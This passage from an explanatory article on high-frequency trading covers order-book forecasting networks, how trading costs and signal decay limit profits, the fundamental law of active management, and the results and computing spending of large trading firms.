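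"Long-run" in this model means hours or a day. The model also has only one informed trader, who can wait because nobody else is using the same information. Competitors would probably force the trader to act sooner, which would make speed more important.

The model helps explain why fast firms can look as if they only trade on news. News trades are large and frequent, so they make up most of a firm's trading from one second to the next, even when the firm earns most of its money by slowly building a position. Foucault and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Carrion, which found that high-frequency firms made much of the profit on their aggressive orders over horizons as long as a day.

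*Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) finds that trading in a major S&P 500 futures contract increased tenfold in the quarter-second after economic news, and that prices responded fully within five seconds. But the profits from fast trading were modest.

Many high-frequency firms, however, avoid holding positions for long. *Fast and slow informed trading* (Roşu, 2019) models a fast trader who dislikes holding inventory. Once this dislike passes a certain threshold, the trader stops betting on the asset's long-term value. The 87% therefore applies to a trader willing to hold a position until the information pays off.

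### Neural networks that read the order book

Aït-Sahalia and colleagues summarised the market with predictors they designed themselves. Other researchers train a neural network directly on the order book, so that it learns which patterns matter. The best-known example is DeepLOB, which Zhang, Zohren and Roberts introduced in *DeepLOB* (2018).

DeepLOB's input is usually the last 100 snapshots of the order book. Each snapshot contains 40 numbers: the price and the number of shares at each of the ten best bids and ten best offers. The first layers apply small sets of weights repeatedly across the list of prices to pick out local patterns, such as an unusually large offer. A recurrent layer processes the snapshots in order and carries information forward from one to the next. The network outputs the probabilities that the midpoint will rise, fall or stay about the same. Later networks replaced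 parts of this design with attention, which gives more weight to the most relevant moments.

Researchers usually grade these networks by their F1 score, which combines precision, the share of "up" forecasts that are correct, and recall, the share of actual rises that the network predicted. If 60 of 100 "up" forecasts are correct and there were 120 rises, precision is 60% and recall is 50%. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, or about 55% in this example. Averaging the scores for "up", "down" and "flat" prevents a network from scoring well by forecasting "flat" every time.

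Most of the early results came from a single public dataset, FI-2010, which covers five Finnish stocks over ten trading days in June 2010. *DeepLOB* criticises this dataset as too short and taken from a less liquid market, so it also uses a year of data from the London Stock Exchange. It trains the network on five stocks, applies it without retraining to five others, and finds consistent performance over a three-month test period.

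Independent tests were less encouraging. Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) rebuilt 15 networks for *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* and tested them on FI-2010 and on six Nasdaq stocks in July 2021 and February 2022. The table shows F1 scores for five of the networks, averaged over several horizons. The last network listed is a simple one with no special design for order books.

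| Network | Originally reported | Retest on FI-2010 | Nasdaq, July 2021 | Nasdaq, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiNCTABL | 80.1% | 82.6% | 61.2% | 59.2% |
| DeepLOB | 78.9% | 71.4% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| AxialLOB | 82.0% | 73.4% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| TransLOB | 87.3% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 50.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 51.8% | 48.0% | 55.5% | 53.1% |

TransLOB had the highest reported score of the 15 networks but came ninth in the retest on the same Finnish data. On the Nasdaq stocks, every network scored between 48% and 61%. BiNCTABL's lead over the simple network shrank from almost 35 percentage points on FI-2010 to less than 6 on the 2021 data.

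Prata and colleagues trained the networks afresh for each dataset, so memorising Finnish stocks can't alone explain the drop. They suggest that the designs themselves overfit FI-2010, which would happen if researchers kept the ideas that worked on those ten days. Nasdaq may also be a more efficient market and therefore harder to predict. The retest was limited because the team had to guess some settings that the original papers left out, and because each Nasdaq dataset also covered only ten days. More training data might have helped, as the London results for DeepLOB suggest.

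Newer networks haven't always improved on older ones. In one comparison in *TensorLOB* (2026), the new network scored 74.0%, while BiNCTABL (2021) scored 77.5%.

### Small models and old information

Giving a network more detailed data may help more than making it larger. In *Event History Over Scale*, Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues (2026) replaced snapshots with the 128 most recent messages, each recording a new order, a cancellation or a trade. Snapshots show how many shares are waiting at each price but not the sequence of events that put them there.

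Their smallest network has 7,203 parameters (adjustable weights). On Apple shares, at a horizon of about half a second, it had an F1 score of 0.665, compared with 0.653 for a snapshot-based network with 1.2 million parameters. On a European electricity market, the scores were 0.651 and 0.617. Across three markets and four horizons, this network or a slightly larger version had the best average score in 11 of 12 cases. On Bank of America shares, the advantage at the shortest horizon was tiny, at 0.735 against 0.733 for the best competitor.

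A small network is also faster. The 7,203-parameter version took about 0.48 milliseconds to produce a forecast on one thread of a laptop processor, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for the network with 1.2 million parameters and 3.5 for DeepLOB. Going by the Intel experiment, forecasting two or three milliseconds sooner could preserve a significant part of a forecast's value. But even half a millisecond is long compared with the winning margin in the London races, which was often only 5 to 10 microseconds. Trading firms use faster hardware, but they also have to choose between computing a better forecast and acting sooner on a simpler one.

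Here too, accuracy falls quickly as the horizon lengthens. The best score on Apple dropped from 0.667 at half a second to 0.400 at about four and a half seconds. Guessing at random among three equally common outcomes would score about 0.33.

Even the higher scores overstate what a trader could earn, because of how the researchers defined a rise. They compared the average midpoint over ten future snapshots with the average over the ten most recent ones. If the price rose five snapshots ago and doesn't move again, the later average is still higher, so the correct answer can be "up" when there is nothing left to gain. This matters most at the shortest horizon, where it may account for some of the high scores. Schaurecker and colleagues also point out that they set the boundary between "flat" and the other outcomes using data from the whole test period, which a live trader wouldn't have.

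### Why 64% accuracy can lose money

Suppose a stock's spread is one tick and its midpoint is about to move one tick up or down. A trader who predicts the direction with 64% accuracy gains an average of 0.28 tick (0.64 − 0.36) before trading costs. But buying immediately costs half a tick, so the trader loses an average of 0.22 tick per share, even if we value the shares at the new midpoint.

To break even on these terms, the trader needs to be right 75% of the time. If the trader also has to sell at the bid, the total cost is a full tick, and even perfect forecasts would make no money. (The 64% that Aït-Sahalia and colleagues measured is for average trade prices, not one-tick moves in the midpoint, so this example shows the size of the problem and isn't an estimate of anybody's losses.)

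The best forecasts are often for stocks where this problem is most severe. In the study by Schaurecker and colleagues, forecasts for Bank of America had the highest F1 score. The stock's spread was a single tick in about 91% of the snapshots, compared with only about 33% for Apple.

We can make the same comparison for the S&P 100 stocks, whose five-second returns had a standard deviation of about 2.3 basis points. If the forecasts are well calibrated, their standard deviation is that figure multiplied by the square root of the R². The typical forecast is therefore about 0.8 basis points at an R² of 12%, and about 0.3 at the 2% that remains after a delay of 100 milliseconds. For a $100 stock with a one-cent spread, buying at the offer costs 0.5 basis points relative to the midpoint. A typical forecast used immediately would cover that cost once but not twice, and one used after the delay wouldn't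 cover it at all.

A trader can improve the odds by acting only on the strongest forecasts. If a model gives an 80% chance of a one-tick rise and a 20% chance of a one-tick fall, the expected gain is 0.6 tick, which is more than the half tick it costs to buy. *LOBERT* (2025) tests this approach with a network pretrained on order messages. The network makes a forecast only when its estimated probability passes a chosen threshold, and the paper reports both its accuracy and how often it makes a forecast. A higher threshold leaves fewer trades, and the method works only if the probabilities are reliable.

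Small differences in accuracy can also lead to very different simulated profits. *Temporal Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (T-KAN) for High-Frequency Limit Order Book Forecasting* (Makinde, 2026, *BILT Student Research Journal*) compares a new network with a version of DeepLOB on FI-2010, with all training days before the test days. The new network had an F1 score of 0.40, compared with 0.34 for DeepLOB. In a simulation with trading costs of one basis point, the new network gained 132% and DeepLOB lost 83%.

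These returns are not credible estimates of real profit. The dataset covers only ten trading days, and the simulation assumes the trader can buy and sell at the midpoint. Prata and colleagues note that nobody can reconstruct the original order book from FI-2010's processed data. They ran their own trading simulation on the 2021 Nasdaq data and concluded that profits were "far from guaranteed".

### How a market maker uses the same forecast

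The 0.28 tick is still valuable to somebody who would pay the half tick to cross the spread anyway, such as an investor who has already decided to buy. Buying now when the model predicts a rise, and waiting when it predicts a fall, reduces the investor's average price without adding a trade.

A market maker can gain more, because its standing orders earn the half tick instead of paying it. Suppose it has a bid and an offer in the stock with the one-tick spread. Without a forecast, each order earns half a tick when somebody trades against it, but the midpoint then moves against the market maker by 0.3 tick on average because of adverse selection, leaving a profit of 0.2 tick per trade.

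Now the model gives a 64% chance of a rise, which adds 0.28 tick to the expected move. If the effects add up, the bid is worth 0.2 + 0.28 = 0.48 tick when somebody sells to the market maker, and the offer is worth 0.2 − 0.28 = −0.08 tick when somebody buys. The market maker should therefore keep the bid and cancel the offer. The forecast was too weak for a trader who pays the spread, but it more than doubles the market maker's expected profit on the bid and avoids an expected loss on the offer.

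But the cancellation has to arrive before any firm with the same forecast buys at the old offer price. The market maker's bid may also go unfilled, because fewer people want to sell when the price is about to go up. The average loss of 0.3 tick in the example depends partly on how quickly the market maker can react, so a faster firm would earn more from the same model.

Cancelling an order also gives up its place in the queue. If the price doesn't rise after all, the market maker has to rejoin at the back and may miss the next profitable trade. Forecasts of timing help it decide whether to cancel. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues predicted the duration of the next ten trades with an out-of-sample R² of 9.8% for the median stock. A market maker that expects to wait a while before reaching the front can leave its order in place and see whether the price forecast changes, but one that is about to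 trade has to decide immediately.

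## How does a forecast barely better than chance make money?

In the one-tick example, a trader who was right 64% of the time lost money. Yet Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, once said that the firm was "right 50.75 percent of the time" and that "you can make billions that way". Aquilina and colleagues quote the remark from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm. Renaissance typically holds positions for days or weeks and trades many securities at once, according to CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020). Prices therefore have longer to move enough to cover the cost of trading than they do with a five-second forecast, and the firm can spread its money over many forecasts.

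### Many small bets

If every bet wins or loses one unit, a trader who is right 50.75% of the time earns an average of 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 units per bet, while the standard deviation of a single bet is almost exactly one unit. Over many independent bets, the average total profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The Sharpe ratio is therefore 0.015 multiplied by the square root of the number of bets per year.

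| Bets per year | Cost per bet | Average yearly profit | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Chance of a losing year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 3.75 | 15.8 | 0.24 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | −50 | 100 | −0.5 | 69% |

With one bet per trading day, the trader would lose money in about two years out of five. With 40 bets a day, losing years would be rare. But a cost of just 0.01 units per bet would take two-thirds of the profit, and at any cost above 0.015 units, more bets would make a loss more likely.

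The same arithmetic can explain Virtu's record of one losing day in 1,238. Aquilina and colleagues note that Virtu's chief executive, Doug Cifu, said around 51% to 52% of its trades were profitable. A firm with only a 51.5% chance of winning each of 11,000 independent one-unit bets a day would average a daily profit of 330 units, with a standard deviation of about 105, and would lose money about one day in 1,200.

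The profit from a given success rate depends on the size of the gains and losses. If Mercer's 50.75% came with gains 10% larger than losses, the average profit per bet would be 0.066 units, more than four times what it would be if gains and losses were equal. If the gains were 5% smaller than the losses, the firm would lose money. It is also unclear from the remark whether Renaissance was counting before or after costs.

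### The fundamental law

Richard Grinold published a general version of this calculation in 1989, and fund managers call it the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio ≈ information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio is a fund's average return above a benchmark, such as a share index, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. It equals the Sharpe ratio if the benchmark is the risk-free rate. The information coefficient is the correlation between forecasts and the returns that follow, and breadth is the number of independent bets per year. If each bet wins or loses one unit, the information coefficient is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong, which is 0.015 in Mercer's case. For 10,000 bets, the law therefore gives the same Sharpe ratio of 1.5.

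Because the information ratio rises with the square root of the number of independent bets, a forecaster with half the skill needs four times as many bets to do equally well. An analyst with an information coefficient of 0.10 who makes 100 independent bets a year has an information ratio of 1. A computer model with a coefficient of 0.01 that makes 10,000 such bets a year has the same ratio.

According to *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management* (Menchero, 2017), Grinold's version of the law assumes that forecasts are equally good for every asset, that the information coefficient is small, and that the investor holds the best possible portfolio for those forecasts. A fund that can't sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) has to ignore much of its model's information about falling prices. Later researchers added a transfer coefficient to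 the formula to account for such restrictions. If the coefficient is 0.5, the fund gets half the information ratio it could have had without them.

The assumption that causes the most trouble is independence. Many practitioners take breadth to be the number of stocks in the portfolio, which Menchero says usually makes the predicted information ratio too high. If N bets have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they diversify risk only as well as this number of independent bets:

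effective number of bets = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the 10,000 bets are spread over 40 stocks on each of 250 days, and the profits on bets made on the same day have a correlation of 0.1. The 40 daily bets then count as about eight independent bets, and the Sharpe ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.68. Adding more stocks would never raise it above 0.75.

Correlation between the stocks themselves can help, however. In Menchero's formula, two stocks whose returns have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33 bets if the investor expects both to rise by the same amount. If the investor expects one to rise and the other to fall, they count as four bets, because buying one and short selling the other cancels their shared movement. This assumes that the forecasts are equally strong in both cases, but it is usually harder to predict which of two similar stocks will do better.

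A model's skill can also rise and fall for all stocks at once. In Ding and Martin's version of the law, which Menchero describes, this variation limits the information ratio however many stocks the investor adds. For a model that forecasts 1,000 stocks each month with an average information coefficient of 0.02, the simple law gives a yearly ratio of 2.2. If the model's true skill varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.04, the ratio is 1.4, and even an unlimited number of stocks would raise it only to 1.7.

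*Estimation Error and the 'Fundamental Law of Active Management'* (2020) uses a simulation to argue that following the law by adding stocks or trading more frequently is often "unreliable and self-defeating". The law assumes that investors know their skill, but they have to estimate it from past data, and every new stock or signal adds estimation errors.

### From R² to a Sharpe ratio

Researchers usually report the accuracy of return forecasts as an out-of-sample R², which we can convert into a Sharpe ratio. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the information coefficient is the square root of the R². For one asset, the Sharpe ratio per period is then:

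information coefficient ÷ √(1 − R²)

Suppose a model forecasts an asset's monthly returns with an R² of 0.4%. The information coefficient is √0.004 = 0.063, and the monthly Sharpe ratio is almost the same. Multiplying by √12 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.22. This counts only the profit from adjusting the position to the forecast, not the asset's average return. If the model could forecast 100 independent assets equally well, the annual ratio would be 2.2, so even an R² this small may be quite valuable.

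The formula gives absurd results at much shorter horizons. The median R² that Aït-Sahalia and colleagues found for five-second returns was 10.5%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.34 for each forecast. With about 1.2 million five-second periods in a trading year, the yearly ratio for a single stock would be about 370.

The calculation leaves out costs. A five-second forecast is typically for a move of less than one basis point. The monthly forecast is less accurate but is for a much larger move. If the asset's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 8%, the typical monthly forecast is for a move of about 50 basis points. A cost of one basis point would be 2% of that move, but more than the entire move in a typical five-second forecast.

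### A quarter of a basis point

Hao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders*, measured how small a cost eliminates the profit. They used records of five stocks on one exchange for a week in November 2010. The records identified the trader behind every order. They used the first two days to find the traders whose purchases and sales had predicted the next price change, roughly a tenth of the total. They then simulated strategies that followed this group's trades over the last three days.

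In the two most heavily traded stocks, the correlation between these trading signals and the next price change was only about 0.02 to 0.2 over horizons from one second to two minutes. Yet the strategies had yearly Sharpe ratios between 16 and 63 before costs. At five seconds in the first stock, the fundamental law predicts a ratio of about 57, but the simulation produced 34. The law assumes that every bet carries the same risk, whereas the strategy probably took its largest positions at the most volatile moments.

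At the five-second horizon, a cost of 0.25 basis points per trade eliminated the profit in the first stock, and 0.35 did so in the second. The study's figures for spreads and trading volume imply that half the spread was about 4 basis points in the first stock and 7 in the second, so anyone who paid it would have lost heavily. The strategies were also hypothetical because they relied on knowing who was behind each trade, which other traders could not have seen.

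When trading has costs, a more accurate model isn't necessarily more profitable. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) shows that profitability depends on how reliable the forecasts are where they determine trades. A model could have a lower average error than another because it does better on quiet days, when no forecast is large enough to act on, and still do worse on the days when it trades.

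### Price impact and capacity

Large investors face another cost, because their own purchases push the price up while they are still buying. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, uses a formula for the value of a position that includes the spread, price impact, risk and the cost of borrowing. Without the last two, a simple version is:

profit = (forecast × size) − (half-spread × size) − (impact × size²)

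The last term contains the square of the size because a larger order moves the price further, and the investor pays that higher price on more shares. Suppose an investor correctly forecasts that a stock will rise by 5 basis points, half the spread is 1 basis point, and price impact adds 1 basis point for every £1 million traded.

| Position | Gain from the forecast | Spread cost | Impact cost | Profit |
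|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £500 | £100 | £100 | £300 |
| £2 million | £1,000 | £200 | £400 | £400 |
| £4 million | £2,000 | £400 | £1,600 | £0 |
| £6 million | £3,000 | £600 | £3,600 | −£1,200 |

The forecast is equally accurate in every row. The most a fund can earn from it is £400, with a position of £2 million, and a fund that had to invest £4 million at a time would gain nothing from it. If the predicted rise were 1 basis point or less, even a correct forecast would earn nothing at any position size.

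Noguer i Alonso argues that competition removes only profits that remain after costs. A statistically sound pattern can therefore last for years even though nobody can make money from it. Even when a forecast is correct on average, a fund that trades with borrowed money might have to sell at a loss before the price moves its way.

*Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* (Jensen, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) found that, in tests covering 1981 to 2020, a portfolio based on standard machine learning forecasts had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of about 2.0 before trading costs. After costs, it returned less than the risk-free rate for an investor whose wealth reached $10 billion by 2020. The model relied too much on short-lived patterns in small stocks, such as the tendency of last month's losers to rebound. Small stocks are expensive to trade, and short-lived patterns require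 a lot of trading.

The researchers then trained a model to choose portfolios directly, with trading costs included in its objective. Its Sharpe ratio after costs was about 20% higher than that of a sophisticated alternative that forecast returns first and allowed for costs afterwards. Value (how cheap a stock is relative to measures such as profits) and company quality, both of which change slowly, were the most important inputs to the new model. Even so, its best achievable results worsened as the investor's wealth increased.

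### Why slower signals can be worth more

Because trading costs money, an investor will probably hold today's purchases for some time, so it matters whether the reason for buying them will still be valid next week. If trading were free, the investor could rebuild the portfolio at every moment and use a signal however briefly it lasted.

*Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen, 2013) works out the best policy when the cost of a trade rises with the square of its size. In each period, the investor should trade a fixed fraction of the way towards an "aim portfolio", a weighted average of the portfolio that would be ideal today without costs and those the investor expects to be ideal on later dates. Suppose today's ideal portfolio gets a weight of 10%, and each later day's gets a tenth less than the previous day's. In the aim portfolio, a signal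 that loses 2% of its strength per day then gets 85% of the position it would have without costs, while one that loses half its strength per day gets 18%.

Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen tested the policy on commodity futures, using signals based on returns over the past five days, 12 months and five years. After costs, its Sharpe ratio was about 20% higher than that of the best strategy that planned only one period ahead.

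Smerlak (2026), in *Optimal Trading Filters and the Value of Predictive Signals*, calculates how much a signal's value depends on its speed. Smerlak, who works at the hedge fund firm Capital Fund Management, compares signals that are equally strong at any given moment but fade at different rates. Without costs, they would all be worth the same. In the simplest case with costs, the share of that value that remains is:

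share kept = (b ÷ (b + θ))²

Here θ is the rate at which the signal fades, and b is the rate at which the investor's best strategy closes the gap between the current position and its target. b is higher when the investor is more cautious or trading is cheaper, and cutting the trading cost to a quarter doubles it. The table starts from a b of 0.1 per day, so the investor closes about a tenth of the gap each day.

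| Average life of the signal | Share of value kept | Share kept if trading costs a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 83% | 91% |
| 10 days | 25% | 44% |
| 1 day | 0.8% | 2.8% |

Even perfect forecasts can be nearly worthless if they change too fast. If the expected return rose and fell in an exactly predictable cycle once a day, the investor in the second column would keep about 0.03% of the value the forecasts would have if trading were free. Following the cycle would require constant buying and selling, so the best policy is to trade hardly at all.

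This result doesn't mean that slow strategies generally beat fast ones. If two signals are equally strong now, the slower one predicts a larger total move because it will keep predicting gains for longer. Real signals also differ in strength, and the R² for five-second returns is many times higher than a typical R² for monthly returns. The result applies to ordinary holdings such as shares, which stay in the portfolio until the investor sells them, and it assumes that risk itself makes a position less attractive.

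Some positions shrink on their own. An options portfolio, for example, loses exposure to market volatility as the options approach expiry, so the investor has to keep buying new options to maintain that exposure. This makes a very slow signal expensive to follow too. In Smerlak's example, where price impact also fades slowly, a slow signal achieves 30% of the theoretical maximum, a fast one 17%, and one of intermediate speed 57%.

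*Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* (2019) explains why it is a mistake to trade only when the next period's expected gain exceeds the cost. A signal that lasts can recover the cost over several periods. A forecast that is worth 0.4 basis points in the next hour and loses a fifth of its strength every hour is worth 2 basis points in total, enough to cover a cost of 1. If it disappears after the first hour, the same trade loses money. Planning ahead helps little with signals that fade so quickly. In simulations for *On the Effect of Alpha Decay and Transaction Costs* (2025), a policy that looked several periods ahead was hardly better than a simpler one when the previous period's signal had less than a tenth of the current signal's predictive power, but substantially better when it had more than a quarter.

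Slowing a strategy can help or harm it, depending on the signal. *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets* (2026) tests strategies based on market diversity, which measures how evenly the market's total value is divided among companies. One version trades on diversity returning to its average, and the other on recent trends continuing. Accounting for trading costs reduced the first version's turnover from 0.40 to 0.15 and raised its information ratio from 0.20 to 0.35, partly because a slower signal predicted better. The trend version's information ratio rose only from 0.25 to 0.29, and it lost more of its forecasting value when slowed too much.

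### What speed adds

Speed can reduce the cost of each bet by letting a firm trade more often through standing orders. It can also increase the number of forecasts a firm can use, because some, such as those for Intel, would expire before a slower firm's orders arrived.

The savings from standing orders can be large compared with the gains from better forecasts. Hao and colleagues matched traders' purchases with their later sales and measured the profit on each pair. When both trades came from standing orders, the profit was about 5.1 currency units higher than when the trader took somebody else's offer both times. An increase of one standard deviation in forecasting ability was associated with only 1.0 to 1.2 units more profit. These figures come from a regression and don't prove that standing orders or forecasting ability caused the higher profit, since traders choose when to use standing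 orders.

To see how speed and forecasting combine, suppose a slow firm makes 10,000 independent bets a year at a cost of 0.01 each. A faster firm pays 0.005 per bet and reaches the market in time to make 20,000. The table gives their Sharpe ratios after costs.

| Share of correct forecasts | Slow firm | Fast firm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| 50.75% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 51% | 1.0 | 2.1 |

At 50.75% accuracy, speed almost triples the Sharpe ratio without improving the forecasts. Raising accuracy to 51% adds 0.5 to the slow firm's ratio and 0.7 to the fast firm's, so the fast firm also gains more from better research. But if the forecasts are no better than a coin toss, both firms lose money. Speed alone is profitable only in trades such as latency arbitrage.

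For forecasts that last for months, the multiplier is close to one. In the table based on Smerlak's formula, cutting trading costs by three quarters more than triples the value of a one-day signal but raises the value of a 100-day signal by only about 10%.

A short-term forecast can still help a slow investor choose when to trade. *Optimal Trading with Alpha Predictors* (2015) gives an example that combines a signal lasting about ten days with another that fades in about 30 minutes. The slow signal determines which position to hold, and the fast one helps decide when during the day to buy or sell. Because of the better timing, the combined strategy earned more after trading costs than the slow signal alone would have earned without them.

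## What do the results of large trading firms show?

The results of XTX Markets suggest that good forecasts can make up for a slower connection, but they don't prove it. In 2016, when it had 74 employees and traded mostly currencies, the firm said it was relying on mathematical models instead of microwave networks. Its three main UK companies now earn a combined £1.7 billion a year. But several of its rivals earn much more, and published results don't show how much of a firm's profit comes from forecasting and how much from speed.

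### XTX's bet on models

In 2016, co-chief executive Zar Amrolia wondered whether "a smart, machine-learning approach" could beat a faster but less sophisticated program. Bloomberg also cited the research firm Greenwich Associates, which thought such models might have an opening because almost anyone could by then lease an ultra-fast system.

XTX now forecasts the prices of more than 53,000 shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and crypto assets. It trades over $250 billion a day with about 300 staff, according to XTX Markets' job advertisement *Quantitative Researcher*. Its research cluster has well over 25,000 GPUs, the chips on which firms train most AI models, and more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of storage.

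In *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*, Chmiel (2026) added up the accounts that XTX's three main UK companies filed for 2025.

| Company | Business | Net revenue (£ million) | Profit after tax (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTX Markets Technologies | Supplies intellectual property to XTX's trading companies for a fee | 3,022.4 | 1,687.5 |
| XTX Markets Trading | Trades shares, bonds and commodities | 849.2 | 21.1 |
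| XTX Markets Limited | Trades shares and currencies | 62.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 3,933.6 | 1,709.4 |

The XTX company that owns the intellectual property made almost 99% of the profit. That share depends on the fees that XTX's companies charge each other, and intellectual property can include fast trading software as well as forecasting models, so the figure doesn't prove that the models earn the money.

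The revenue total may also count some money twice, because Technologies' fees may come partly out of the other two companies' revenue. The profit total doesn't have this problem, because the company that pays a fee deducts it as a cost. Both totals leave out XTX Research, a partnership with 30 partners. McMurray's *Pay at XTX Markets rose modestly for most employees* reports that it paid them an average of almost £20 million each in 2024. Those payments total nearly £600 million, and they are better evidence of how highly XTX values research than any press statement.

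The revenue is equivalent to about $5.2 billion. If XTX traded $250 billion on each of 250 days, it earned an average of roughly 0.8 basis points per dollar traded. A margin this small could come from slightly better forecasts or from keeping a small part of the spread.

XTX says in the job advertisement that latency matters, along with costs, risk and capacity (how much money a strategy can use), and that it works on time scales from microseconds to weeks. It also lists experience with low-latency systems as useful. XTX's success is good evidence that a firm can prosper without being the fastest, but it doesn't show how much the firm would earn on a slow connection.

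### Is computing power a barrier to entry?

In the presentation published by the Bank of Canada, XTX explains why markets are hard to predict even with so many processors. The data is noisy, and any real advantage is usually "tiny and fleeting". The signal also changes over time, so a pattern that a model learned correctly may no longer hold when the firm trades on it. Even an impressive backtest, which simulates a strategy on past data, can be a false positive. According to the job advertisement, a model with a good backtest "may still be useless in the market".

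The presentation also calls the necessary computing power a "massive barrier to entry" and predicts that the number of market makers will fall. XTX Markets already owns a very large cluster, so it gains if potential competitors decide that catching up would cost too much. The presentation also says that larger models eventually bring diminishing returns and that a market with very few market makers could be fragile, and XTX has less to gain from these points.

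The barrier hasn't stopped other large firms. Jane Street, a New York trading firm, is looking for another 100 to 200 megawatts of data centre capacity, partly to train models that forecast prices, Yang reports for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. By comparison, the first building at XTX's new site in Finland is designed for 22.5 megawatts. *MIFIDPRU Disclosures* (Sees, 2025), a regulatory document for XTX Markets Limited, lists the entry of new competitors among the company's business risks.

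Profit doesn't closely follow the number of processors either. Quadrature, a London firm that trades only its founders' money, made $8.7 billion in trading profits with 246 employees, according to Hedgeweek's *London quant fund Quadrature generates $8.7bn in trading profits* (2026). McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* lists 2,000 GPUs and over 20,000 ordinary processor cores for the firm. Quadrature seems to have earned more than XTX with less than a tenth as many GPUs, although firms describe their equipment loosely and may not update the figures.

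Quadrature is also better evidence for forecasting than XTX is. It uses machine learning to find trades that pay off over hours to days, so a delay of a few microseconds should barely affect its profits. It returned its outside investors' money in 2018 because it thought growing further could reduce its returns, as one would expect if its own trades were moving prices. But we can't infer much about the quality of its forecasts from the $8.7 billion unless we know how much money was at risk. It would be a return of 17% on average positions of $50 billion, but only 4% on $200 billion.

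### Larger firms with mixed businesses

The largest trading firms do several things at once. Sen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Jane Street's trading revenue for 2025 was $39.6 billion, compared with $12.3 billion for Hudson River Trading and $12.2 billion for Citadel Securities, a large American market maker. The figures come from people who know the results and, in Jane Street's case, from company documents.

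| Firm | 2025 result | Time scale of trading | Computing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion revenue | Very brief price gaps to positions of several months | Tens of thousands of GPUs, plus rented capacity |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion revenue | Less than a second to weeks | A cluster "larger than most national labs", plus rented capacity |
| Quadrature | $8.7 billion trading profit | Hours to days | About 2,000 GPUs |
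| XTX Markets | About $5.2 billion revenue | Microseconds to weeks | Over 25,000 GPUs |

Results for 2026 have been higher still. Jane Street had trading revenue of $16.1 billion and a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter. Sen attributes this partly to volatile markets and partly to "medium-frequency" strategies, which hold positions for several minutes to days. Hudson River's revenue was $6.4 billion in the same quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue*. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.4 billion, almost as much as in the whole of 2025.

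Both firms are spending heavily on processors. Jane Street's contracts with two computing companies, CoreWeave and Crusoe, are reportedly worth $19 billion in total. The Crusoe contract is worth about $13 billion over five years, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. That averages $2.6 billion a year, or about 7% of Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue. Hudson River also has a multi-billion-dollar contract with CoreWeave. *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure* (Faridi, 2026) describes the contract as support for trading research and machine learning.

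Such spending shows where the firms expect to earn money, but it can't explain the revenue they had already earned, including the record 2025 revenue that helped pay for the spending.

GPUs also don't replace fast trading hardware. A firm can spend days training a model on GPUs, but once the model is in use, an order may have to leave within a fraction of a microsecond. For that, trading firms use other chips, including some whose circuits they can configure for a single task. Firms still compete over a few nanoseconds at Eurex. Optiver, an Amsterdam market maker with net trading income of €4.6 billion in 2025, has invested in McKay Brothers, which runs ultra-low-latency networks.

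### Why profits don't reveal their source

Virtu and Renaissance hold positions for very different lengths of time, yet executives of both have described success rates only slightly above 50%. Virtu reported in its 2014 filing that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. That record is far too steady to be luck, but the small advantage behind it could have come from forecasting, a fast connection or the spread.

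Revenue also depends on market conditions. When prices move sharply, investors trade more and market makers charge wider spreads. If a firm's trading volume and its profit per trade both rise by 40%, its revenue almost doubles without any improvement in its models or its network. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge as Jane Street and Citadel Securities drive record* (2026) reports an estimate by the research company Crisil Coalition Greenwich that the revenue of all non-bank trading firms rose by 45% in 2025. XTX's rise of 43% was therefore about average, and we don't need its bet on models to explain it.

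The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024) reports that trading firms' revenue fell in early 2023 as markets calmed down. The calmer markets probably caused the fall, since it is unlikely that all the firms' forecasts suddenly became worse. Crisil says it isn't clear whether the recent revenue is a lasting change or a peak caused by unusually favourable conditions.

Customers' orders are another source of income. In 2025, XTX traded €177 billion of British and European shares directly with its clients, away from the exchanges. XTX Markets (2026) reports that this business averaged €693 million a day over the year and €1.02 billion a day in April, when tariff announcements unsettled the markets. Even the April average is well under 1% of the firm's total daily trading. But these figures exclude XTX's clients in currencies and other markets, so we don't know how much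 of the firm's revenue depends on access to customers.

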